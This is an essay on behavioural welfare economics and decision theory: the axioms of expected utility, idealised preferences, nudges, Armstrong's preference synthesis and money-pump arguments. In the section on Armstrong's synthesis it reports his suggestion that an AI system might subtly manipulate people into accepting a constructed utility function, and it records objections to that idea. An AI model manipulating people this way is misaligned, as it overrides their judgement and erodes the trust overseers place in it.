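That figure depends partly on how Herweg and colleagues treated people who did nothing. They count as an intentional violator anyone who never wanted an assistant, broke the rule and changed nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people only conflicts with rules those people had selected, so such a person had nothing to revise. Herweg and colleagues are right that leaving these people out hides some genuine rejections of the rule. But a person may also decline an assistant because she likes making her own decisions, and may leave her choices unchanged because she is tired after an experiment of about 90 minutes.

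In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, presenting some of the choices in different ways. They then showed the students where their answers conflicted and let them reconsider, without asking them to endorse any rules. On average, the reconsidered answers fitted almost all the axioms better. In an earlier version, Benjamin and colleagues describe the one exception as related to regret, the motive that Herweg and colleagues had made visible in their gambles.

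### The evidence for each axiom

Support for **transitivity** is fairly strong when a violation looks like a slip. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of it, one gamble was clearly better, so people who chose in a circle probably weren't paying attention. Herweg and colleagues used gambles in which regret gives people a reason to choose in a circle. Although 68% of their participants initially endorsed transitivity, more of the clear violations were intentional than mistaken.

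People corrected violations of **irrelevant alternatives** more often than violations of the opposite rule, in the laboratory and online. Herweg and colleagues did not include this rule, so it has not been tested with gambles chosen to give people a reason to break it.

**Dominance** was the most popular rule in both laboratories, endorsed by 90% of participants in Ohio and 83% in Bonn. Yet 85% of those who endorsed it in Ohio broke it at least once, and they corrected only 29% of their violations. In Bonn, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common. People who endorse the rule may still have trouble seeing when it applies. In the €30 example, they have to add up chances across columns to notice that one gamble dominates the other.

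The results for **independence** conflict. Benjamin and colleagues found that students' choices moved closer to independence after they saw a one-stage gamble beside the equivalent two-stage gamble. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as readily as to fit independence. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who violate independence are rejecting it, but they also suggest that people may not understand what it requires, and their data fit either explanation.

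Branch independence and the sure-thing principle, which Savage relied on, have the least support. The 55% correction rate in Ohio comes from only 22 violations of branch independence, all on a single question. In Bonn, only 40% of people endorsed branch independence, and most of the clear violations were intentional. Humphrey and Kruse found that reading arguments barely changed the number of people who violated the sure-thing principle.

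**Consistency** meant different things in the two laboratories. In Ohio it meant giving the same answer to the same question twice, and people corrected 79% of their violations. Bayle and colleagues found no clear difference between this correction rate and the rate for the opposite rule, but so few people selected the opposite rule that the comparison was unlikely to detect one. In Bonn, consistency meant treating two gambles alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes, even if they paid out in different events. Someone who cares about regret has a reason to treat such gambles differently, and most of the clear violations were intentional.

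### Keeping the violation or dropping the rule

People who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it are the hardest to interpret. Some probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In Ohio, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise a given rule and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance. In another version, which charged people $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

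Others may have been making an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person can accept a rule in general and still prefer to break it in a particular case. Such a person isn't necessarily mistaken about the rule or the case. Dropping a rule in this experiment only meant that the person would rather choose for herself, which is weaker than rejecting the rule.

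A person's revision towards an axiom is good evidence about her if she understood the rule, heard the case against it and still wanted to change her choice. Savage probably met these conditions, since he knew Allais's position well, but a student who changes an answer after reading one screen may not.

Evidence about one person also does not carry over to another. Herweg and colleagues could classify about half of their participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule and 24% corrected every violation they made. The other 52% kept every violation and rejected the rules they had broken. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a retirement adviser could improve people's savings by enforcing the assumptions of expected utility. This may work for clients like Savage, but the adviser would have to find out which clients those are.

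## What a person would prefer after better reasoning

Savage changed his answer after thinking the problem through. Most people never examine their choices so closely, but an adviser can still ask what they would prefer if they did. Philosophers call the answer an idealised preference. It is an attractive standard because the aims come from the person, and her mistakes are the choices she would not make with better information and reasoning. But someone has to decide which improvements to imagine.

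### The fully informed adviser

On the simplest version, something is good for a person if she would want it for herself once she knew everything. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives a counterexample. Suppose that someone who had absorbed all publicly available information would no longer want to read or learn. Her wants suit a person with nothing left to find out, so they are no guide for a first-year student who knows very little and enjoys studying.

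In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version in which the informed self gives advice. The informed self is the person as she would be with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, making no errors of reasoning and never failing to take the means to her ends. Something is good for the actual person if her informed self would want her to want it, were the informed self about to take her place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. The informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids.

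Michael Smith defended a related view in 1994, that an act is desirable for a person in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in those circumstances. To be fully rational, she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly and revising her desires to make them more coherent and better justified as a set.

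The three versions give this advice to the student:

| Version | Question to ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | What would she want for herself if she knew everything? | To stop reading |
| Railton's | What would her informed self want her to want in her present ignorance? | Probably to go on reading |
| Smith's | What would she, if fully rational, want herself to do in her present ignorance? | Probably to go on reading |

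The answers include "probably" because knowing everything might change what the student cares about. If her informed self has lost interest in learning, that self may not care whether the student learns either. Railton's and Smith's accounts rule out advice meant for someone with different knowledge, but not advice based on different values.

Railton and Smith also disagree about how much the answer can vary between people. For Railton, a person's informed self keeps that person's psychology, so two students in the same position could get different advice. Smith holds that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances, where the circumstances include the tastes of the person concerned. He accepts that if they would not agree, nothing is desirable in his sense.

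Either version could help the woman with the coin bet, since her informed self would know how long losing $100 would trouble her.

### One judge for every life

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be as well informed as these theories require. Someone who has read about life in a convent may still not know what it is like to live there, so a fully informed adviser would apparently need first-hand experience of every life open to the person being advised.

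Sobel considered two ways she might get it. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then she could never experience, for example, an Amish life led in ignorance of what the rest of society offers. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. That would let her experience the sheltered life, but she would then need some outlook of her own from which to compare the memories of people who cared about different things.

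The order in which someone experiences the lives matters too. A quiet life may seem restful to someone who comes to it first, and dull to someone who has just lived through ten adventurous ones. Rosati argued that an adviser must have some personality, and that it affects which lives she can appreciate. If she has the student's present personality, she may be unable to appreciate a life that would change it. If she has a different one, the student can reasonably ask why she should defer to the adviser.

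The best reply is that Andy's adviser only has to compare two jobs, not every life Andy could lead, and Andy could learn most of what he needs by spending a week in each. If the order in which he tries them changes which one he prefers, the adviser can leave them unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do when someone's choices conflict. This works well for jobs but less well for someone deciding whether to have a child, because becoming a parent may change the outlook from which she would compare the two lives. Idealised preferences will often be incomplete on such questions.

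### Why idealise?

David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005. If a theory says that something is good for people because they would want it if they were better informed, he asked, why should it not use the wants they actually have? Good light helps people to read a clock because there is a correct time for their answer to match. Information could help people to recognise what is good for them in the same way only if things were good for them whether or not they would want them, and the theory denies that.

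Sobel (2009) gave the most convincing explanation of why someone who thinks that people's attitudes determine what is good for them has a reason to care about information. Suppose a diner orders sweetbreads because she thinks they are a kind of pastry. Her enthusiasm is for pastry, and we learn almost nothing from it about her attitude to offal. Telling her what sweetbreads are lets her form an attitude to what she ordered.

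This answer justifies correcting misunderstandings, but it gives less support to Smith's demand for more coherent desires. A man who wants to be healthy and also wants cake may understand both fully. An adviser who asks him to give one up needs some other justification.

### Joe and the cafeteria

Behavioural economists have proposed a standard much like Smith's. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose any of them. Nudges are meant to help people choose what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this programme depends on an implausible account of the mind.

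They develop an example that Thaler and Sunstein had used. Joe goes to a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is more prominent on the counter, and would even pay slightly more for it. The director wants to arrange the counter in the way that best serves Joe's own preferences. The charge against her runs as follows:

1. Joe's choice depends on the display, which has no bearing on his interests.
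2. The director's standard is what Joe would choose without limits on his attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. She wants this standard to express Joe's judgement of what is good for him, not hers.
4. The standard must favour the same food under either display. Otherwise it cannot help her to choose between displays.
5. Joe must therefore be able, at least in principle, to reason his way to a preference that no display affects, even though his ordinary psychology gets in the way.
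6. Psychologists have given no reason to think that people in general have this ability.

Infante and colleagues call the imagined owner of this ability an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that the method works only if people are built as if they had such an agent inside them, though they don't accuse economists of believing that Joe literally has one.

The sixth premise draws on how psychologists explain Joe's behaviour. A prominent display directs his attention to one food, and he gives more weight to its good points. This mechanism explains his choice of cake and his choice of fruit equally well. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

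To test whether better reasoning would help, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing all published information. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that nothing he knows or cares about determines how much health a given pleasure is worth. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and taking it breaks no principle of reasoning.

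If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could pick a ranking arbitrarily and keep to it. But the director could not discover which ranking he had picked, and it would hardly count as Joe's.

The argument does not apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who buys the same electricity at a higher price has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Cake and fruit have no such objective ranking.

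### Correcting a patient's answers

The same dispute arises over a method that Han Bleichrodt and colleagues devised for doctors who have to choose for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments, and the answers conflict with expected utility. She fits prospect theory to them, removes the extra weight on losses and the distortion of probabilities, and chooses using the expected-utility model that remains. For the woman with the coin bet, this method replaces her loss weight of 2.25 with 1 and recommends the bet.

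Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient made. With the median weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, going from certainty to a 99% chance reduces the decision weight by about 0.088, while going from 11% to 10% reduces it by only about 0.009. This difference can explain why someone makes Allais's choices, A and D. But if you tell her that an outcome has a 1% chance and then ask her what its chance is, she will say 1%. Although she chooses as if she had misjudged the probabilities, her choices don't show that she did.

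Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend the method more modestly, as the best available when a decision is urgent and the data are poor. Infante and colleagues don't object to using it this way, which they compare to an economist's model of unemployment that assumes every job seeker has one home, although some have two and others have none. A doctor may adjust her patient's answers so that she can calculate with them, but this gives her no grounds for telling him, once he wakes up, that his original answers were mistaken.

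### Does regret settle it?

Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ within* that economists can identify what a person would prefer without believing in an inner rational agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts are good evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets, and therefore that he would choose fruit if he reasoned well.

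In their rejoinder, also titled *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say more about Joe. He thinks that small pleasures matter too, and that people can be slaves to their resolutions. When he is not hungry and looks at his waistline in a mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria hungry and found that he had brought only enough money for fruit, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Each regret reflects what he is attending to at the time. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self raises the same difficulty that Bernheim and Rangel identified, because his answer may also vary with the situation.

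Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that economists can recognise an unbiased presentation. People may choose one gamble over another, yet put a higher price on the rejected one when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased. In another experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, whereas students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12, and it is hard to say which group got the value wrong.

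Hausman and his critics may be describing different people. Hausman's inference is strong if Joe regrets his binges even when he is hungry and looking at a cake, but weak if his regret comes and goes with his appetite. A friend could find out which is true by asking Joe at several times of day.

### Coherence without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck tries to defend Hausman's conclusion with a different idea of rationality, structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she formed them. For example, if she intends to reach an end and believes a certain step is necessary and up to her, she should intend to take that step. Beck defines her purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met all such requirements but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. She need not have any hidden ability to reach this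 state by reasoning, and a friend might have to point out the conflicts.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is his, but intends to take the cake. He can become coherent either by deciding to take the fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Either way he changes one intention, so neither result is obviously closer to the actual Joe.

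Beck suggests breaking the tie with other evidence, such as the common observation that health is usually good for people. He can do this consistently because he treats purified preferences as evidence about a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of. But the tie-breaker comes from outside Joe's attitudes. Beck also leaves open how to measure closeness. Attitudes are hard even to count, since someone who believes that there are fewer than nine planets may or may not have a separate belief that there are fewer than eleven. Beck suggests counting the changes needed instead.

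A further difficulty is that the Joe in the rejoinder doesn't believe one cake will ruin his health, so his attitudes may already be coherent when he takes it. Beck's method would then have nothing to correct.

### Ends and means

Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues that economists cannot simply appeal to hidden preferences. If these are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against a preference they already have. That may be true of a smoker who has resolved to stop, but it is not true of most people who make Allais's choices. If the preferences are only hypothetical, they may have as little to do with the person as the all-knowing reader's wants have to do with the student.

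Her solution is to judge choices by what people want for its own sake. Joe wants health, pleasure and a reasonable bill. He forms a preference between cake and fruit only when he has to choose, by weighing these wants against each other. If he takes the cake because he thinks it contains no sugar, he has made a mistake by his own standards. If he understands both foods and his wants are too vague to decide between them, he can take either without making a mistake.

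This gives Bernheim and Rangel's ranking a justification that does not depend on an inner agent. When Joe chooses cake under one display and fruit under another, both choices may be acceptable ways of balancing his wants, so the director should leave the two foods unranked. Thoma thinks this removes much of the motivation for Sugden's alternative, which stops ranking outcomes and counts people as better off when they have more options. She admits that if the director should respect Joe's judgement about his ends even when he is wrong, it is not obvious why the director may overrule his judgement about means.

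Bernheim has also narrowed what he counts as a mistake. Thoma reports that, on his current view, a choice is a mistake only if the person misdescribed the options to herself, in a way that conflicts with the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen something else. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out limitations of Sugden's approach.

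A thought experiment by Bernheim shows how to detect one such mistake. In it, a machine copies all of a person's future choices exactly. Alice, who set off for the café without foreseeing the donut shop, learns what the machine will do and chooses a route for it. She now knows that it would stop for a donut on her original route, so she might send it the long way round. This is essentially the same decision she faced before, so if she decides differently, she had misunderstood where her original route would lead.

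Economists can apply a similar test to savings. An offer may state a sum and an interest rate, or the amount the saver will eventually receive. Someone who sees only the sum and the rate might pay to learn the final amount, but someone who sees the final amount has no reason to pay to learn the rate. The saver's own behaviour suggests which presentation she understands better. Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi used people's choices under the simpler presentation to evaluate two short courses on compound interest. The courses were equally good by the usual measures, such as test scores, but only one reduced the average size of people's errors.

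These methods work when one presentation is clearly more informative, but they do not help the cafeteria director, because Joe can see both foods well under either display.

### Armstrong's synthesis

After proving with Mindermann that the same behaviour fits any aims, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way for an AI system to build a utility function from what happens inside a person's head. He begins with partial preferences, in which a person compares two situations that differ in one respect within their own mental model of the world. Examples are the thought "I wish I were rich" and a fear of walking down a particular alley. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels it.

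At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind, so the system must also infer how she would answer hypothetical questions. Armstrong limits these to questions that take her one short step from her present situation, because a long conversation might create preferences she did not have before.

The system then groups similar preferences, extends them to cases the person has not considered, puts their weights on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others.

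Suppose Joe's concern for his health favours fruit with a weight of 3, his concern for his appearance favours fruit with a weight of 2, and his enjoyment favours cake with a weight of 4. Fruit wins by 5 to 4. But Joe also wishes he cared less about his appearance. If this wish reduces the weight on appearance to 0.5, cake wins by 4 to 3.5. If the system had questioned him while he was hungry, the weight on enjoyment might have started at 6.

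The designer has to make a choice at every stage:

| Stage | What the designer must decide |
|---|---|
| Finding partial preferences | Whether to count feelings the person disowns, such as a fear of flying |
| Asking questions | How far a question can go before it creates its own answer |
| Setting weights | How to compare strengths, and how much to discount answers about extreme situations |
| Combining them | Whether to add everything up, or to give extra protection to preferences about what sort of person to be |
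| Applying preferences about preferences | Which ones can change which others, and what to do with those that refer to themselves |
| Checking the result | What would count as a disaster |

Armstrong calls the result a construction, not a discovery, and acknowledges that treating the contents of mental models as preferences is itself a normative assumption. He hopes that the remaining choices will not matter much, because any reasonable version would include strong preferences against terrible outcomes. This is plausible for human extinction but less so for Joe's lunch, where a small change in one weight reverses the answer.

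One reader of the proposal pointed out that once the designer has fixed the procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Another wanted more positive conscious experience in the world, but had no idea how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system was having any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet extend such a preference to new cases.

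The synthesis idealises people much less than Railton or Smith does. It supplies utilities, and the system relies on its own view of the facts rather than the person's probabilities. This corrects for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the system keeps his wish for happiness and respect and steers him towards someone else. But the synthesis does not require people to reflect, so a bigot's utility function will remain bigoted.

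People may also reject the result simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggests involving them in constructing it. He adds that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the system less. Agreement obtained by manipulation would also be no evidence that the function was right.

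### Regret as a normative assumption

Armstrong has also suggested using regret to separate aims from mistakes. The theorem about planners and rewards still applies, because saying "I wish I had taken the bet" is also behaviour. To learn anything from it, an observer has to assume that sincere regret shows which option was better by the person's own standards.

Suppose the woman refuses the coin bet and later regrets it. Given the assumption, accepting must have had a higher reward than refusing. This rules out the explanations that nothing matters to her and that she always chooses best. It doesn't rule out the explanation that she always does the worst thing, which also implies that she should have accepted. To rule that out, the observer needs a matching assumption about gladness and another choice that she is glad she made.

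The assumption needs limits. If she accepts a good bet and loses $100, she may regret it because of how the coin landed, even though the choice was sound when she made it. An observer might therefore count only regrets she would have felt before seeing the coin. Joe's case requires another limit, because his regrets depend on whether he is hungry or looking in the mirror. If every sincere regret counted, the observer would have to conclude both that cake is better than fruit and that fruit is better than cake.

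## Why a utility function with a prior is proposed

After deciding which of a person's choices to count and which to treat as mistakes, an adviser still has to put the result in a form that gives advice about choices the person has not yet faced. A commenter in the 2009 exchange thought a utility function and a prior would be a reasonable form. The main mathematical reason for this view is Savage's proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they had both. Other theorists argue that people who don't meet the conditions will end up paying for things they could have had for free.

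### Savage's theorem

For Savage, an act is anything that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Staying in job A gives Andy one outcome if his department survives and another if it closes. Savage's theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, is about a person's preferences among all such acts, including imaginary ones. It assumes that:

- her ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and obeys the sure-thing principle
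- she ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state
- if she would rather bet on one event than another for a $100 prize, she would also do so for any other prize she wants
- she prefers at least one outcome to another
- if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

Savage adds a technical condition for acts with infinitely many outcomes. Given all his assumptions, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a utility function, ranks every act as the agent does. An older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern takes the probabilities as given, whereas Savage constructs them from preferences, as Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*.

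The construction starts with bets. Suppose Andy can choose between a bet that pays $100 if his department closes and one that pays $100 if ten coin flips produce one of a chosen set of sequences. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and he doesn't mind which one he bets on, so he treats them as equally likely. He would rather bet on the closure than on 204 of the sequences, but he prefers 205 sequences to the closure. His probability for the closure is therefore between 0.1992 and 0.2002. More flips narrow this range toward a single number. The method assumes that $100 is worth as much to Andy if he loses his job as it is if he keeps it.

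The probabilities then give the utilities. Suppose staying scores 1 if the department survives and 0 if it closes. Andy finds the safe job exactly as good as a gamble that gives him the better outcome on 768 of the 1,024 sequences and the worse one on the rest, so the safe job scores 0.75. The earlier scores of 100, 20 and 80 represent the same preferences on a stretched and shifted scale, because his preferences don't determine the size of the units or the position of zero.

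Finally, Andy can replace each outcome of an act with a gamble he finds equally good. The sure-thing principle lets him do this one state at a time. Staying becomes a 0.8 chance of the better outcome and swapping becomes a 0.75 chance, so he stays. Any act with a limited number of outcomes reduces in this way to a single chance of the better outcome, which is the act's expected utility.

The theorem provides a utility function and a prior only for preferences that are already coherent. No utility function and prior fit someone who makes both of Allais's choices, and the proof gives her no basis for deciding which one to change. The theorem also doesn't establish that the probabilities are reasonable. A man can meet all of Savage's conditions even if he is almost certain, because of a dream, that his department will survive.

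### Beliefs, values and new evidence

With ten states and four outcomes, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible acts, too many to ask a client to rank. A utility function and a prior rank them all using eleven numbers: nine probabilities, since the ten must sum to one, and two utilities, since the other two set the scale. The adviser can then evaluate acts that nobody has seen the client consider.

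The format also keeps what a person values apart from what she believes. A patient knows best how bad it would be to live with constant pain, while her surgeon knows how often an operation causes it. If a new trial halves the estimated risk, the surgeon can change one probability without asking her about pain again. If he had recorded only that she preferred drugs to surgery, he could not tell whether the lower risk would change her preference.

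Thornley describes results that give a further argument for using probabilities and updating them by the standard rule. They show that people are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, if their degrees of belief break the laws of probability or if they update by any rule other than the standard one.

Suppose Andy plans to raise his probability that the department will close to 0.6 if there is a hiring freeze, although the rule gives 0.43. Before the news, he sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if the department closes. The price is $43, and the sale is cancelled if there is no freeze. If there is a freeze, he willingly buys the ticket back for $60 and is $17 down. The bookmaker also sells him, beforehand, a ticket that pays $10 if there is a freeze. Andy gives a freeze a probability of 0.28, so he pays $2.80. Overall, he loses about $10 if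 there is a freeze and $2.80 if there isn't. The bookmaker needed to know how Andy would update, but didn't need to know anything about the company.

The complete class theorem, which Thornley also discusses, applies the idea of avoidable loss to whole policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Andy's four policies have these average scores:

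| Policy | If the department survives | If it closes | Best when the prior probability of closure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 100 | 20 | Below 0.1 |
| Swap only after a freeze | 96 | 56 | Between 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Always swap | 80 | 80 | Above 0.4 |
| Swap only if there is no freeze | 84 | 44 | Never |

In both states, the last policy does worse than swapping only after a freeze, so no prior could justify it. Each of the others is best for some prior. If Andy avoids dominated policies, he will therefore act as if he had a prior, even if he has never thought of a probability. But the theorem takes the scores as given and assumes that his ranking of the results is complete and transitive, so it supports the prior far better than it supports the utility function.

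### A money pump

The money pump is the best-known argument for the utility function that appeals to avoidable loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example set in 1955, in which a university dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

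She has contract A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. She then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

If she knows what he is planning, she can stop him. If she accepted the second exchange, she would also accept the last and end up with A and $60 less. She prefers to keep C, so she makes the first exchange and refuses the second. She has paid $20 for a job she prefers, which is no loss by her own standards.

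Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that a different series of offers defeats this defence. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays $20 | She would go on to take B | Accepts |
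| 2 | She gets B | She would go on to take C | Would accept |
| 3 | She gets C | She keeps A | Would accept |

The table works from the bottom up. She would take C at the third offer, so at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and A with $20 less. She pays the $20 as long as it is worth less to her than A's advantage over B, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. With a longer series, Gustafsson gets her to pay over $1,000,000, provided that a little extra money with every job would not change her preferences between them.

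Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences needs these premises:

1. If someone prefers one thing to another, there is some small price she would pay to get it.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
3. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen.
4. Someone who has not yet chosen irrationally will choose rationally, and can count on herself to go on doing so.
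5. Someone could make her the whole series of offers.
6. If preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, Gustafsson's argument does not depend on how likely such offers are. He is arguing that the preferences are irrational, not that she will lose much by having them.

### From cycles to expected utility

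An argument against cyclic preferences is far from showing that people should maximise expected utility. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump does not even establish transitivity. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent in both cases. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, and she has no reason to pay to swap cups she likes equally. Mongin reports that Gustafsson extended the argument in 2010 to cover such cases, but he had to replace the options with gambles and add a principle about choosing between them.

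Allais's choices can also cost someone money. Suppose a woman has gamble D, a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Before revealing the winning ticket, the organiser will announce whether it is one of the first eleven. If it is, she may exchange D for a certain $500,000, and she knows that she would. Because she would make the exchange, D is now no better than C, which she likes less. The organiser offers to cancel the exchange for $1. She pays, although she could have kept D for free by refusing both offers. If she would instead turn down the certain $500,000 after the announcement, a similar series of offers would lead her to pay $1 to keep A in the other pair.

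The woman with gamble D may not have done anything foolish. Beth similarly walked an extra minute to avoid the donut shop, although she could have taken the short route and walked past it. Gustafsson accepts that paying at the first offer seems rational for someone with cyclic preferences, but he blames the preferences that made it necessary. The same answer would apply to the woman with gamble D.

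The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also requires continuity. If a person prefers the best of three outcomes to the middle one and the middle one to the worst, she must also prefer a gamble between the best and the worst to the middle one when the chance of the best is high enough. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid any risk of death, however small, violates this condition. She does get a lower risk for her penny, though the reduction may be tiny. Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument".

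Thornley objects to writers on AI who treat such arguments as theorems. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not involve losses, and the Dutch book results are only about beliefs. According to Thornley, no theorem shows that everyone who fails to maximise expected utility is open to avoidable loss. A commenter under the post answered with a short proof that someone who puts a price on every exchange and cannot be money-pumped must have transitive preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it does not show that such a person must maximise expected utility.

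### Describing outcomes more finely

Rohin Shah, who also led the experiments on learning error models, objected that maximising expected utility may not rule out any behaviour. He was arguing against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI system must pursue goals. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one doesn't show that a system has goals. The candidate in the dean's office could likewise say that she values "contract A after three exchanges" more than "contract A from the start", and so got what she wanted for her $60.

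Gustafsson replies that two outcomes should count as different only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. He discusses a man who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering may make him feel like a coward, and he may reasonably care about that. "Home" is then two different outcomes, and his preferences are consistent.

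This reply keeps the axioms from being empty, but it requires a judgement about what people may reasonably care about. We need the same kind of judgement about regret to decide whether Allais's choices are a mistake.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but adds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. People who want advice can easily supply part of that connection by saying what they care about. If the candidate says she cares about her rank and salary, not the number of exchanges, the adviser can believe her, and the money pump then counts against her preferences.

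### Options that nobody can rank

Thornley argues that incomplete preferences need not lead to loss. He illustrates the possible loss with a person who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to either. Suppose this person trades the egg for the album, then trades the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither trade goes against the person's preferences, but together they mean paying a dollar for something the person already had.

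Unlike the candidate, he could have refused at either step without going against his preferences. Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this rule, the man will not pay a dollar to get back the egg he gave up. If he knows the offers in advance and his strict preferences are transitive, the rule never requires him to act against a preference, and it protects him from every money pump that exploits incompleteness.

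John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, suggested the simpler rule of exchanging only for something strictly better. This is what taw did in 2009 by answering no to both exchanges. The rule prevents the loss of the dollar but can make the man miss a gain. If someone offers him the album for his egg, and would then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album, he refuses the first exchange and never gets the dollar.

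Gustafsson objected to Thornley's rule in the comments on Thornley's post, arguing that by the second exchange the man can no longer have the egg for free, so having once had that option gives him no reason to refuse. Gustafsson added that the man could avoid the loss equally well by completing his preferences. Thornley replied that his claim was about how advanced AI systems might behave, not about what rationality requires.

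For advising people, Thornley's rule seems good enough. The man needs only to remember what he gave up, which is much easier than working out the difference in value between the album and the egg in dollars. Gustafsson can call this irrational only by insisting that past options never matter, and many people will find that harder to accept than leaving two keepsakes unranked. The rule does fill in some gaps in the man's ranking over time, since once he has chosen the album, he acts as if he prefers it to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley thinks the man would choose as if his preferences were complete only after he had turned down a wide range of options, which might never happen.

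This dispute matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If people may leave some options unranked, his argument against strict cycles still holds, but his overall case for expected utility fails.

### Does the loss give her a reason to change?

The candidate might deny that she lost anything, because each $20 bought her a contract she preferred to the one she had. She might say that her critics add up the payments and ignore the three improvements.

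The difficulty is worse for someone who values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. Her valuations imply that $1 is worth the same as $2. She therefore has no consistent standard by which buying apples for $2 and selling them for $1 makes her worse off, or by which becoming more coherent would be an improvement.

Few people are so evenly divided. If the dean shows the candidate what she started with and what she ended up with, she will see the same job with and without $60, and will almost certainly prefer to have the money. If she holds that preference more firmly than her preferences between the jobs, she has a reason to revise one of her preferences between the jobs. That reason comes from her own preferences rather than from rationality in general. In the experiments on transitivity, some people gave up their cyclic preferences when they saw them, while others deliberately kept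 them.

The size of the likely loss also matters to an adviser, even if it doesn't matter to Gustafsson. Another commenter under Thornley's post doubted that people would meet many money pumps unless someone was trying to exploit them, and pointed out that removing a cycle has its own drawback, since it means giving up one of the preferences in it. Most people lose money through false information, pressure or overlooked fees, and coherent preferences give little protection against these.

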